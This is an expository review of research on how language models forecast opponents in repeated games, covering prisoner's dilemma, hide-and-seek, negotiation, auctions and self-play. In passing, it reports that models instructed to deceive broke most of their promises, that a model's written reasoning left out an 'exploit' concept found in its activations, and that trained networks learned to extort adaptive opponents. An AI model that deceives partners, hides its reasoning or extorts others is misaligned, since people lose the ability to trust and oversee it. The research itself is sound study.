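Models trained to reason often predict the opponent before they act, without a special prompt. In November 2026, Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of thirty rounds, 50 against each of the five standard programs. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they recorded the probabilities of its own two moves as well as the belief readings described in the opening section.

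The table compares the readings before the first sentence with those after the last. The best action against grim trigger is to cooperate until the first defection and defect after that.

| Opponent | Names the right opponent: before → after | Probability of the best action: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
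| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Reasoning improved the choice of action against every opponent except tit-for-tat, partly because it made the model defect more in general. The probability of defecting rose from about 0.3 to between 0.83 and 0.94 against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or played randomly. It also rose against tit-for-tat, from 0.29 to 0.65, but defecting was the wrong choice against that opponent.

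The timing of the changes is better evidence that beliefs guide actions. In a typical trace, the reading of the opponent settled on its final value 29 per cent of the way through when the opponent always defected, 40 per cent when it always cooperated and 88 per cent when it played tit-for-tat. The reading of the model's own move settled only at 98 per cent. In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model switched to defection only about five sentences after reaching high confidence in its prediction about the opponent.

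To test whether models act on their predictions, the researchers ran a regression across all the games, predicting each change in the belief or action reading from earlier changes in both. For all five opponents, earlier changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. The difference was largest against always cooperate and smallest against grim trigger.

Such a regression shows which reading changes first, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. The prompt told the model to consider first what its opponent was likely to do and then which action would serve it best, so the sequence may partly reflect the instructions. The researchers also found that deleting single sentences from the traces changed what the model was likely to write later. This is evidence that the text matters, although a sentence about the opponent may contain more than a belief.

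Against tit-for-tat, the model did not always cooperate even when it had identified its opponent correctly. It named tit-for-tat at the end of 51 per cent of rounds, and its average probability of cooperating was 0.35. Even if it cooperated only in rounds where it had named tit-for-tat, its average probability of cooperating in those rounds would have been at most 0.69, which leaves a probability of at least 0.31 for defecting. A single defection against tit-for-tat lowers the model's score very little in this game, so some of those defections may have made little difference.

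### How the model lost the right answer

The model named the wrong opponent at the end of almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat. In 94.6 per cent of those rounds, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same trace. In one round-10 example, the probability of tit-for-tat twice rose almost to 1 and fell back, then returned to 1 around sentence 50 and stayed there for a time. At sentence 67, the model revisited one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75, it had reasoned its way out of the correct answer, and the probability of defecting had started to rise.

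Tirapongprasert and colleagues call such cases premature commitment, because the model rarely reconsiders a wrong belief once it has settled on one. The 94.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the model found the right answer and then dropped it. The model already answered tit-for-tat in 49 per cent of rounds before it began reasoning. The readings also fluctuated a lot and the traces were long, so tit-for-tat could have appeared by chance. If it had an independent one-in-twenty chance of being the top answer after each sentence, it would appear at least once in 95 per cent of 60-sentence traces. It would be useful to compare this figure with how often tit-for-tat appeared in traces where the model correctly identified a different opponent.

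The errors also grew over the match. The average probability the model assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while the model's own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Each time the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in the next round. The model treats that as hostility and defects again, so mutual defection becomes more common and tit-for-tat becomes harder to distinguish from always defect.

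The prompt shows only the last ten rounds, so tit-for-tat and always defect eventually become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the model cooperates for three rounds and defects from round 4 on. Tit-for-tat then cooperates through round 4 and defects from round 5 on. In round 14, the prompt still shows the opponent cooperating in round 4, which rules out always defect. In round 15, it shows only rounds 5 to 14, in which both players defected every time. Naming always defect is therefore an error in round 14 but not in round 15.

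The limited record only partly justifies the model's play. A player that considered tit-for-tat, always defect and a triggered grim trigger equally likely should still test the opponent. At the 70 per cent continuation chance in the prompt, the cautious test from the theory section, which begins with a single cooperation, earns a weighted average of 1.16 points a round, compared with 1 for continuing to defect. But the model's probability for tit-for-tat moved close to one in many games and close to zero in many others, instead of staying near one third. If the model put nearly all the remaining probability on always defect, continuing to defect was the best response to its belief, so the failure in those games was mostly overconfidence.

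The written trace may also omit some influences on the choice. A method that estimates which words a model's intermediate activations make it more likely to write later detected "exploit" and related words 605 tokens before the trace first mentioned exploitation. Many such words never appeared in the trace. The model may therefore have defected partly because of a concern that the question about its opponent did not capture.

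### What GPT-5.4 did with a correct belief

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues more directly separated what models infer about an opponent from how they use it, with the hide-and-seek game described in the opening section. A player gains 1 point for winning a round and loses 1 point for losing. The opponents are learning programs. The simplest tracks how often the model chooses each side, and the more advanced ones also model how the other player learns.

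In a small test on recorded matches, GPT-5.4 forecast the opponent's next move and then chose its own, 54 times with each of three prompt formats. Every choice was the best response to the forecast the model had just reported, so any loss came from the forecasts.

The researchers then told GPT-5.4 what it had been unable to infer, the probability its opponent assigned to GPT-5.4 choosing a particular side. Across 54 decisions from six matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7 per cent) with its own estimate of that probability and 52 times (96.3 per cent) with the true value. The squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

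Using that number takes very little reasoning. A hider avoids the side where it expects the seeker to look, and a seeker goes where it expects the hider to be, so in either role GPT-5.4 could win by doing the opposite of what its opponent expected. The researchers measured how much expected payoff each choice lost compared with the best one. True beliefs reduced this loss by 0.19 points per decision compared with GPT-5.4's own estimates, and by 0.30 compared with beliefs shuffled between matches. GPT-5.4 also used the number when it was wrong, as the shuffled beliefs made its choices about 0.11 points worse than its own estimates did.

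GPT-5.4 can also do the opponent's calculation if it knows the rules. When the researchers gave it the opponent program's exact updating rules and let it carry its own results from round to round, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions. It has difficulty working out from past moves alone which rules the opponent follows and what the opponent now expects.

Asking for more explicit beliefs did not solve this. In a separate set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4 forecast the opponent's move, and in one version it also reported what the opponent expected GPT-5.4 to do. Forecast error was slightly smaller in that version, 0.059 compared with 0.064, but the difference could easily be chance. The reports of the opponent's expectation had more than twice the error of always answering 0.5. A predictor trained specifically on this task achieved a forecast error of 0.019 from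 the same observations, so they did contain useful information.

### When predicting first makes play worse

Social chain-of-thought does not help every model. Xie and colleagues tested a similar format in live matches of 50 rounds. Before choosing, the model wrote down the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply. With GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off, this format raised its score as a hider against the most advanced of the three learning programs by 9.0 points, or about four and a half extra wins. As a seeker, it gained only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

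The same kind of format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 points as a seeker and 32 as a hider against a simple program that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. These comparisons used older runs with somewhat different settings, and one hider prompt was ambiguous, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The smaller Qwen2.5-7B shows how a written prediction can fail to help. A hider should avoid the predicted side and a seeker should choose it, but the model tended to avoid it in both roles. It named the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 rounds as a hider but in only 394 as a seeker, which is worse than chance. It always played the reply it had named, so the mistake came in working out the reply from the prediction.

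Training improved play more easily than prediction. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored −13.5 as a seeker and −14.4 as a hider against the same learning program. Training it on good moves from recorded games raised these scores to +2.3 and −1.2. Random play would average about 0, so most of the improvement could have come from becoming less predictable. A version that was also trained to write out predictions improved its play too, but its forecasts had a squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always predicting 0.5.

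Training on the simulator's true values had mixed results:

- When the researchers included the opponent's beliefs among the training targets, Qwen2.5-7B's reports of those beliefs were still less accurate than a constant.
- When they trained it only to forecast the opponent's move and told it the opponent's type and settings, its squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. The constant scored 0.059.
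- In new matches, withholding the type and settings raised this forecaster's error from 0.012 to 0.052.
- Further training in which half of the examples omitted this information left an error of 0.034 without it, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the information always present. Forecasts improved for the two more advanced learning programs but got worse for the simplest.

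Another version received rewards for accurate forecasts and for making its prediction, its named reply and its move agree. These three steps agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but the forecasts were worse than a constant forecast and the model lost 4.4 points a match. A model can therefore act consistently on its predictions and still lose because they are bad.

### Moves and beliefs from separate prompts

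When a model writes a forecast and a move in the same answer, it can read the forecast before choosing the move. Kingston and colleagues prevented this in games with hidden information, using Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. They had the model choose its move first, then asked for its belief in a separate prompt that did not show the move. Across more than a million decisions, they checked whether each move was a best response to the stated belief.

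The models' moves passed this test only 39 to 53 per cent of the time. Random legal moves would have passed 36 to 38 per cent of the time, because many decisions have few options and several can be equally good. Even the 53 per cent rate is therefore much weaker evidence that the model uses its beliefs than it would seem on its own.

Some of the agreement was also coincidence, because the models often made the same move whatever they could see. An equilibrium player would vary its move in 38 of the combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of those the model never varied its move. Where the models responded to their situation at most decisions, Qwen's moves passed the test 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's passed 17 points more often, and OLMo's passed 4 points less often. Making the models' answers slightly random removed much of the repetition but hardly changed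 the overall agreement between moves and beliefs.

The mismatch does not prove that the models ignored their beliefs. The belief prompt specified an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent, so the models' stated beliefs and moves may have been based on different opponents. The scoring also assumes equilibrium play for the rest of the hand, and another move could have been reasonable for a model that would play differently later.

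GPT-5.4's perfect record in hide-and-seek is not directly comparable, because it gave its forecast and move in the same answer and had only two moves to choose from. A fair comparison would give one model both versions of the test with the same description of the opponent. If the model's moves matched its beliefs only when it had written those beliefs down first, it would need a written forecast to act on what it believed.

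### Keeping several hypotheses

Some researchers have built the step from prediction to action into a program around the model. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, extended Hypothetical Minds, the program that helped GPT-4o infer rules in rock-paper-scissors. Their version, also tested with GPT-4o, keeps several descriptions of the opponent's strategy and uses the three with the best records. After each round, a description's score *V* changes to

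*V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The program relies on a description once its score reaches 0.7. A description that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row. One wrong prediction then drops even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, and two correct ones bring it back above the threshold. The program can therefore respond quickly when an opponent changes, but it also loses confidence in a correct description after a single random move. A Bayesian learner that expected occasional random moves would not.

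Liu, Zhang and Wen argue that the original program often predicts well but fails to use its predictions to play better. In the new version, the model also reviews how much better it could have done in the last round, then uses this review and the prediction to revise its strategy. In their rock-paper-scissors tests, the new version earned the most against every opponent, although the original did about as well against programs that always made the same move.

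The prisoner's dilemma example points to a different problem. The original program defects against tit-for-tat, correctly predicts that tit-for-tat will defect in return, and defects again. With the payoffs used, ten rounds of this earn 28 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last would earn 56. The program is acting on its prediction, but it predicts only the next move. To find that cooperating earns more, it would have to predict how the opponent will react to its own moves.

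The new version returned to cooperation in the example shown, but the published formulas don't explain why. They compare the payoffs of different moves while holding the opponent's move fixed. On that comparison, defecting earns 4 points more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 2 more if it defects. The model's written review must have taken later rounds into account in some way that the formulas leave out.

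The evidence that models use their predictions better is also indirect. The researchers report earnings but not the accuracy of the predictions, so better predictions could explain part of the gain. They also ran each match only five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o without any added program did best against three of the six opponents, including grim trigger. The researchers' convergence proof assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed and is among the descriptions the program considers. The second condition did not hold in the earlier rock-paper-scissors experiments when GPT-4o failed to think of the right rule.

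### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

A longer simulation can show how an opponent might react to each possible move. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested this in repeated negotiations, including one between a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with costs of 43. Reading the record of earlier negotiations was not enough on its own to improve performance, which mostly stayed the same over 20 negotiations between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

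The model first comes up with five different strategies and writes a message for each. A second copy of the model, or a smaller model, reads the record and plays the opponent. The program simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message and sends the one that led to the best result. When the simulated opponent is unsure how the real one would respond, it is told to assume the response that is best for the agent. This encourages the agent to try new offers, which could help it escape situations where neither player tests whether the other would cooperate.

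Good simulations depend on good predictions. If the simulated opponent's probabilities are off by at most 0.02 at each of five turns, the expected reward of any plan is off by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected reward of the plan that does best in the simulation is therefore at most 0.20 below that of the best plan against the real opponent.

The researchers also tested versions without some of the steps. The table shows each version's gain in average reward over the plain model in the buyer-seller game, with the buyer's gain first. The reported margins of error are mostly between 1 and 3.

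| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model picks the best of several messages, without simulation | +0.7 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +18.1 | −1.8 / +10.6 |
| Simulated opponent, messages not based on different strategies | −1.2 / +2.8 | +1.6 / +11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
| Simulated opponent, messages based on different strategies | +3.0 / +2.8 | +10.0 / +18.5 | +4.8 / +14.7 |

Basing the messages on different strategies made a larger difference than simulation did. Averaged over the three models, it added 6.4 to the buyer's gain and 7.7 to the seller's. If the version without simulation chose from equally varied messages, as the labels imply, simulation added 5.0 for buyers and 1.8 for sellers. Much of the improvement therefore came from having better messages to choose from, which doesn't require models to predict better or to use their predictions better.

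The simulations became more accurate with experience. As the record grew, the message that did best against the simulated opponent was more often the one that did best against the real one. The method therefore seems to improve both the model's predictions and its use of them, but the published rewards do not show how much each contributes. Running the whole method with the real opponent's model and instructions inside the simulator would help to separate the two. If rewards rose sharply, poor predictions would be the main limit. If rewards barely changed, the model would already be predicting well enough, and further gains would have to come from better options or better choices among them.

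## What happens when both players are learning

Most of the opponents in these experiments were programs. When two language models play each other, each learns from moves that are partly shaped by the other's learning. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers such matches, but only for players that find the exact best response to everything they believe. In 2026, Kang extended it to agents that act on a single guess drawn from their belief, which is closer to how language models behave. Kang's experiments fit the theorem, but a separate program did the planning for the language models. There is still little evidence that language models learn to predict each other without such help.

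### Acting on a single guess

Kang calls the method posterior-sampling best response. The agent draws one opponent strategy at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that strategy, and then plays the best response as if it were certain that the opponent was using it.

To measure how much payoff an agent loses by this shortcut, Kang scales payoffs so that the payoff from the rest of the match is always between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If its guess and the opponent's strategy are both drawn from this belief, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. When they agree, the agent plays the best response, and when they don't, it may earn nothing. Under the agent's own belief, sampling therefore lowers its expected payoff by at most 0.18 compared with the best response to its whole belief. In general, the limit is one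 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.5 for two equally likely strategies and falls to 0 as the agent becomes certain of one.

The actual loss is often smaller, and it approaches the limit only if some cautious plan would do almost perfectly against both strategies. For example, if the agent has no such plan, each response might earn 1 against the strategy it targets and 0 against the other. If these are the agent's best options, responding to the likelier strategy earns 0.9 on average, while sampling which strategy to respond to earns 0.82.

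Sampling can even help players escape mutual defection. In the earlier example, two tit-for-tat players kept defecting because each gave the other only a 0.03 probability of playing tit-for-tat, which was too low to justify a test. An agent that samples a new guess about its opponent's strategy every round would guess tit-for-tat about once in 33 rounds and cooperate. The opponent would cooperate in the next round, revealing its strategy.

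The same randomness can also end stable cooperation. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 that its opponent is playing grim trigger and 0.1 that it is playing "always cooperate". The two strategies look identical while both players cooperate, so the agent learns nothing more about which it faces. A patient agent should keep cooperating, because a single defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good. But an agent that samples one of the two strategies every round draws "always cooperate" a tenth of the time and defects to exploit it. The chance that it defects within ten rounds is 65 per cent.

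### What the convergence theorem assumes

Kang proves that, with probability one, play eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of an equilibrium of the remaining game and stays there. The theorem applies to players whose forecasts of the realised path become accurate and whose strategies eventually become nearly best responses to them. A grain of truth guarantees accurate forecasts. The theorem does not cover the class of games that Norman's argument could not handle, which includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

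For agents that sample, Kang adds two requirements. Each agent must have a finite list of candidate strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and as the match goes on, its belief must concentrate on candidates that would all give it the same payoffs as one another, whatever it did next. The second requirement is stricter than accurate forecasting, because the agent must also learn how the opponent would respond to moves the agent hasn't made. For example, grim trigger and always cooperate don't meet it as a pair if the agent never defects, because they differ only in how they respond to defection.

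Kang's lists therefore leave out strategies such as always cooperate. The list for the prisoner's dilemma contains grim trigger, always defect and six repeating patterns, such as two cooperations followed by a defection. All of these except grim trigger defect at least once in the first four rounds, so if the opponent follows grim trigger and both players cooperate, four rounds are enough to rule out the other seven.

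This check assumes that the opponent follows one of the listed strategies. In a match between two sampling agents, the opponent's real strategy is the whole procedure of updating, drawing and responding, which is not on the list. Adding it would not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a longer list changes the first agent's best response, so the second agent needs a longer list too, which changes its own best response, and so on. The forecasts may still turn out right, because a sampling agent that happens to cooperate throughout produces the same path as grim trigger, but Kang's check of the lists does not establish that they will.

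The result for sampling agents also assumes that each agent follows its chosen plan for the rest of the match. In the experiments, the agents instead drew a new guess every round. This can cause the accidental defections described above until the evidence has ruled out every wrong candidate, after which it makes no difference.

Kang also proves a weaker result for players that predict only the next move and respond to it, as in social chain-of-thought. If all players do this without randomness and their predictions become accurate, each eventually plays the best response to the others' actual moves. Play then settles on an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

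### Five games between copies of Qwen

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model from 2026, playing against a copy of itself. Each match had 200 guaranteed rounds and then a 75 per cent chance of another after every round. The games were the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and three others based on markets and aid. In each game, the prompt could name a cooperative target for the players to follow.

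| Game | Equilibrium of a single round | Cooperative target |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Both choose the same option | The same, either fixed or taking turns |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Promotions (two rival brands) | Both discount | They take turns to discount |
| Samaritan's dilemma (helper and recipient) | Helper helps, recipient shirks | Helper helps, recipient works |
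| Lemons (seller and buyer) | Low quality, no sale | High quality, sale |

Kang compared three methods. In the first, Qwen chose a move directly, with its reasoning mode switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own. In the third, called sampling, it picked a strategy for the opponent from a list, and a program worked out the best response. Kang ran 20 matches for each combination and scored rounds 190 to 200. The table gives the percentage of rounds that met each standard, in the order direct choice / predicting first / sampling.

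| Game | Any equilibrium, payoffs known | Target, payoffs known | Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Target, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15.0 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
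| Samaritan's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 5.0 / 75.0 |

Nearly every method passed the "any equilibrium" test when the payoffs were known, but the test is easy to pass. A round succeeds if the two moves match either a single-round equilibrium or the cooperative target. In the four games with two actions each, half of the possible pairs of moves qualify. In the Samaritan's dilemma, a helper who always helps guarantees a perfect score, because both of the recipient's replies count. The result also depends only on the players' moves, so two players who cooperated unconditionally would pass even though their strategies do not form an equilibrium.

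The lemons game is an odd exception. The pairs that chose directly scored 0, meaning that in every scored round the buyer either bought a low-quality product or refused a high-quality one. When the same model had to learn the payoffs from experience, it scored 94.5 per cent.

Only the sampling method followed the cooperative target when the payoffs were known, and its two scores of 99.5 per cent correspond to a single missed round out of 220. Kang concludes that agents can sustain cooperation if they infer the opponent's strategy and plan ahead, but that predicting only the next move is not enough.

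### What Qwen contributed

Under the sampling method, Qwen only had to name the opponent's strategy. Kang's program then did the planning by simulating the coming rounds with each of its candidate strategies against the named one and choosing the candidate that earned the most. In these runs, the prompt contained the line "Strongly expect Player A to play with strategy", followed by the name of the cooperative strategy. A program that copied that name would probably have scored about as well as Qwen.

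Kang describes the experiment as a test of whether the agent can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. That is useful to know, but it provides little evidence about whether two models would form those beliefs themselves. The experimenter also gave both copies matching expectations, so the copies didn't have to work out which equilibrium to play.

The comparison with the other two methods is also less fair than it looks. Their prompts named the same target, but the predict-first prompt also asked which option was best "in this round". In four of the games, following that instruction means abandoning the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 in the current round, while cooperating earns 3. The scores of 0 may therefore show only that Qwen followed the instruction.

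Both simpler methods scored 0 in the battle of the sexes, and short-sightedness cannot explain this. Matching the other player is best even in a single round, so a player that believed the prompt and looked only one round ahead would have followed the target perfectly. It seems more likely that Qwen did not use the belief it was given.

In the matches with unknown payoffs, each player saw its own payoff after every round with random noise added. The program again used a formula to learn the payoffs. It kept a list of possible values for each one, including the true value, and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If both scores come from the same matches, as they appear to, both players in the sampling pairs cooperated in 73 per cent of the scored rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and both defected in the rest. Three cooperating pairs out of 20 would produce the 15 per cent for predicting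 first.

A better test of the model would keep the planning program and change only the source of the guesses. Kang's program can already infer the opponent's strategy by formula, without calling Qwen. Comparing the formula's guesses with Qwen's when the prompt names no strategy would show how well Qwen infers its opponent's strategy. A second comparison could let Qwen reason freely about the rest of the match and choose its own moves. The prompt's instruction to give recent rounds more weight would also have to change, because Bayes' rule would not favor recent rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

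### When two copies fall out of step

Without a planning program, two copies of the same model can easily misread each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* paired copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from 2025, in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each intended move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, so a defection could be an accident.

In one match without messages, the players cooperated until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The other retaliated, but by then the first had gone back to cooperating. Each kept answering the other's previous move, so they took turns defecting. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

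Two players following tit-for-tat would have the same problem. After one accidental defection, they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. With a 10 per cent error rate, both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds in the long run.

A Bayesian player would be more patient at first. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that its opponent intends to cooperate rather than defect, and that each defection is nine times as likely from an opponent that intends to defect. One defection lowers its confidence to 68 per cent, and a second lowers it to 19 per cent. But if the second defection was a response to the player's own retaliation, it is much weaker evidence of hostility. A player that ignores how its own moves affected its opponent's will give up too soon. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B seemed to make this mistake against tit-for-tat.

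Messages helped players recover from mutual defection. Across 15 matches for each pairing, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* found that players with neutral instructions returned to cooperation after 9 per cent of mutual defections without messages and after 22 per cent with them. These players broke only about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while players instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent. The experiment recorded no forecasts, so it is unclear whether the messages improved the players' predictions or just made them more willing to forgive.

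### Revising a strategy while others revise theirs

Agents can also learn between matches by rewriting the instructions they follow. This is difficult when all the agents do it at once. A revision may look good only because the opponents happened to play badly, or bad because they had just improved.

In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with language-model agents that keep a short written list of strategic rules. A second model proposes changes to the list. Their program plays the old and new versions against the same stored copies of earlier opponents, with the same random events, and adopts a change only if the new version earns enough more than the old one. The comparison method revised its rules after reflecting on recent results, without this check.

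In one experiment, four agents bid in sealed auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. At equilibrium, each agent bids 75 per cent of what the item is worth to it, but the agents started at about 90 per cent. After 15 rounds of revision, the agents that tested their changes were closer to equilibrium than those that did not. They could have gained 0.010 on average by switching to a better bidding rule, compared with 0.049 for the others.

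This auction is a weak test of learning about opponents. If the agents' valuations are spread evenly from zero, as the 75 per cent figure implies, a bidder facing three rivals who all bid 90 per cent of their valuations should still bid 75 per cent of its own. An agent could therefore find the equilibrium without noticing that its rivals were changing. The tested agents also accepted far fewer revisions than the others, which drifted away from equilibrium, so part of their advantage may have come from changing less.

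In the second experiment, firms with private costs chose how much to produce, and each firm's best choice depended more directly on what its rivals did. The gap between the groups with and without testing was smaller there, with final distances from equilibrium of 0.065 and 0.077 respectively. Both groups ended closer to equilibrium than they started. A control group that accepted just as few revisions, but at random, would show how much the testing itself contributed.

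### How learning invites extortion

An agent that learns to respond well to its opponent also gives the opponent a way to influence it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this with small neural networks trained from scratch on the prisoner's dilemma. These networks are not language models, but they also learn in context.

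In their game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Consider a player that cooperates 75 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. An opponent that always defects soon earns 0 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. Against the opponent that always cooperates, the first player averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25.

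When a player uses a strategy that game theorists call extortion, a patient opponent that predicts that player perfectly should cooperate and accept the smaller share. Extortion works because only the opponent adapts. Refusing to cooperate would leave both with nothing, but an opponent that always best-responds to its forecasts cannot threaten to do so.

Weis and colleagues show in three steps how extortion can lead to cooperation:

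1. They trained a network against many simple opponents, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after every possible outcome of the previous round. The network learned to work out which kind it faced and to find the best response within a match.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, earning more by pushing it to cooperate on unequal terms.
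3. They let two extorting networks play and train against each other. Both became more cooperative, within matches and over the course of training.

The third step depends on the players changing, since two copies of the 75 per cent player above would soon stop cooperating if neither changed. Each time a player cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 2*q* on average, where *q* is the chance that the other player answers with cooperation. When *q* is above one half, both players gain in the long run by cooperating more. If training makes both players more willing to cooperate, *q* rises, and so does the gain from cooperating. This simple calculation leaves out much of what the networks do, but it shows how pressure from both sides can push play towards equal cooperation.

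Weis and colleagues then combined the steps. Each network played half of its matches against another learning network and half against a random simple opponent, without being told which it was playing. Under two different training methods, the networks ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity at the start or removed the simple opponents, the networks ended up defecting against each other. This supports the explanation, because in both cases the networks no longer needed to learn about their opponent from its play. For one of the training methods, though, removing the simple opponents also changed the data used for initial training, so that result is weaker evidence.

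When the researchers tested the third step with the more standard training method, some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection. Whether this happened depended on the random starting point.

The most direct lesson for language models is about the second step. A model that adapts well within a match could be extorted by another that has learned, or been instructed, to exploit that adaptation. Researchers could test this by having a model play against the 75 per cent program and recording the model's forecasts. If it predicted the program correctly and still accepted 0.5 a round, it would be losing out because of how it responds.

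### When an agent's own choice is evidence

The standard theory has another problem when an agent plays a copy of itself. The theory treats the two players' simultaneous choices as separate, so knowing one gives the agent no new information about the other. But the agent may reason that both copies are likely to make the same decision.

Suppose an agent playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the opening section, believes there is a probability *m* that the other player will make the same move it does. Cooperating earns 3*m* on average and defecting earns *m* + 5(1 − *m*), so cooperating is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent with the ordinary belief that the other player's move does not depend on its own always does better by defecting.

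Meulemans and colleagues extend Bayesian learning to agents of the first kind, whose hypotheses describe the whole world, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own future actions as well as everyone else's, and uses what it learns about itself to predict similar agents. A language model does something similar when it continues a record of play, since it can predict both players' moves. Weis and colleagues used a practical version of this idea as one of their training methods.

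In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the world, including how its choices relate to those of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this kind of equilibrium, copies of an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, which no Nash equilibrium allows.

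The belief that supports the subjective equilibrium may be wrong. Suppose two copies always cooperate because each is sure that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. Their forecasts are right every time, but because neither ever defects, neither finds out whether its belief is true. The earlier problem of untried moves now applies to the opponent's move in the same round as well as its later reactions.

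Even identical language models may behave less alike than this reasoning requires. Models usually sample their answers, so two copies with the same prompt can choose differently. Suppose both copies cooperate at the same unknown rate, and every rate is equally likely. Whichever move an agent finds itself making, it should then expect a 2/3 chance that its copy makes the same one. This is just below the required 5/7, so defecting is still better.

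The history of play weakens the link further. After ten rounds in which the two copies cooperated in 14 of their 20 moves, the agent's own next move changes its forecast of the other copy's move by only about 0.04, because it already has a good estimate of their shared rate of cooperation. Once one copy has defected and the other has not, their prompts also differ, because each reads the history from its own point of view. This gives them less reason to make the same choice. Copies that reason their way to a firm answer could remain more closely linked, but researchers would need to measure this in each case.

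When two copies of a model cooperate in self-play, they may have learned each other's strategies, or they may share a habit or assume that they will choose alike. Any of these could make their forecasts accurate. Matches between different models would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Different models predicting each other

Few experiments record two different language models' predictions of each other during a match. The clearest example is the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*, where both players forecast each other's next action every turn and stated their confidence.

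The average errors given earlier don't show whether a model learned about its opponent. To show learning, the model's error would have to fall from early to late turns, and by more than the error of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. This comparison is needed because a crisis that settles into a steady pattern becomes easier for any method to predict.

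The confidence levels could provide further evidence of whether a model is learning. A model that is learning should become more confident as its forecasts improve and less confident after an opponent surprises it. If its confidence rose regardless of accuracy, it would resemble the misspecified learner described earlier, which became certain of the wrong hypothesis.

Other studies that match different models against each other don't record forecasts. Long and Teplica recorded only contributions, for example, and Shi and colleagues collected ratings of trust. Xie and colleagues do measure forecasts about opponents that learn, but those opponents are programs, whose true probabilities are known.

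Researchers could estimate the true probabilities for a language model too, by running the opponent's prompt many times at each point in the match and counting its choices. With 100 runs, the estimate would usually be within 0.10 of the true value. They could then compare three kinds of match in the same game: two copies of one model, two copies of another, and one of each. If forecasts improved at the same rate in all three, the models would be learning from the record. If forecasts were accurate from the first round, but only between copies, the models would mostly be relying on similarity.
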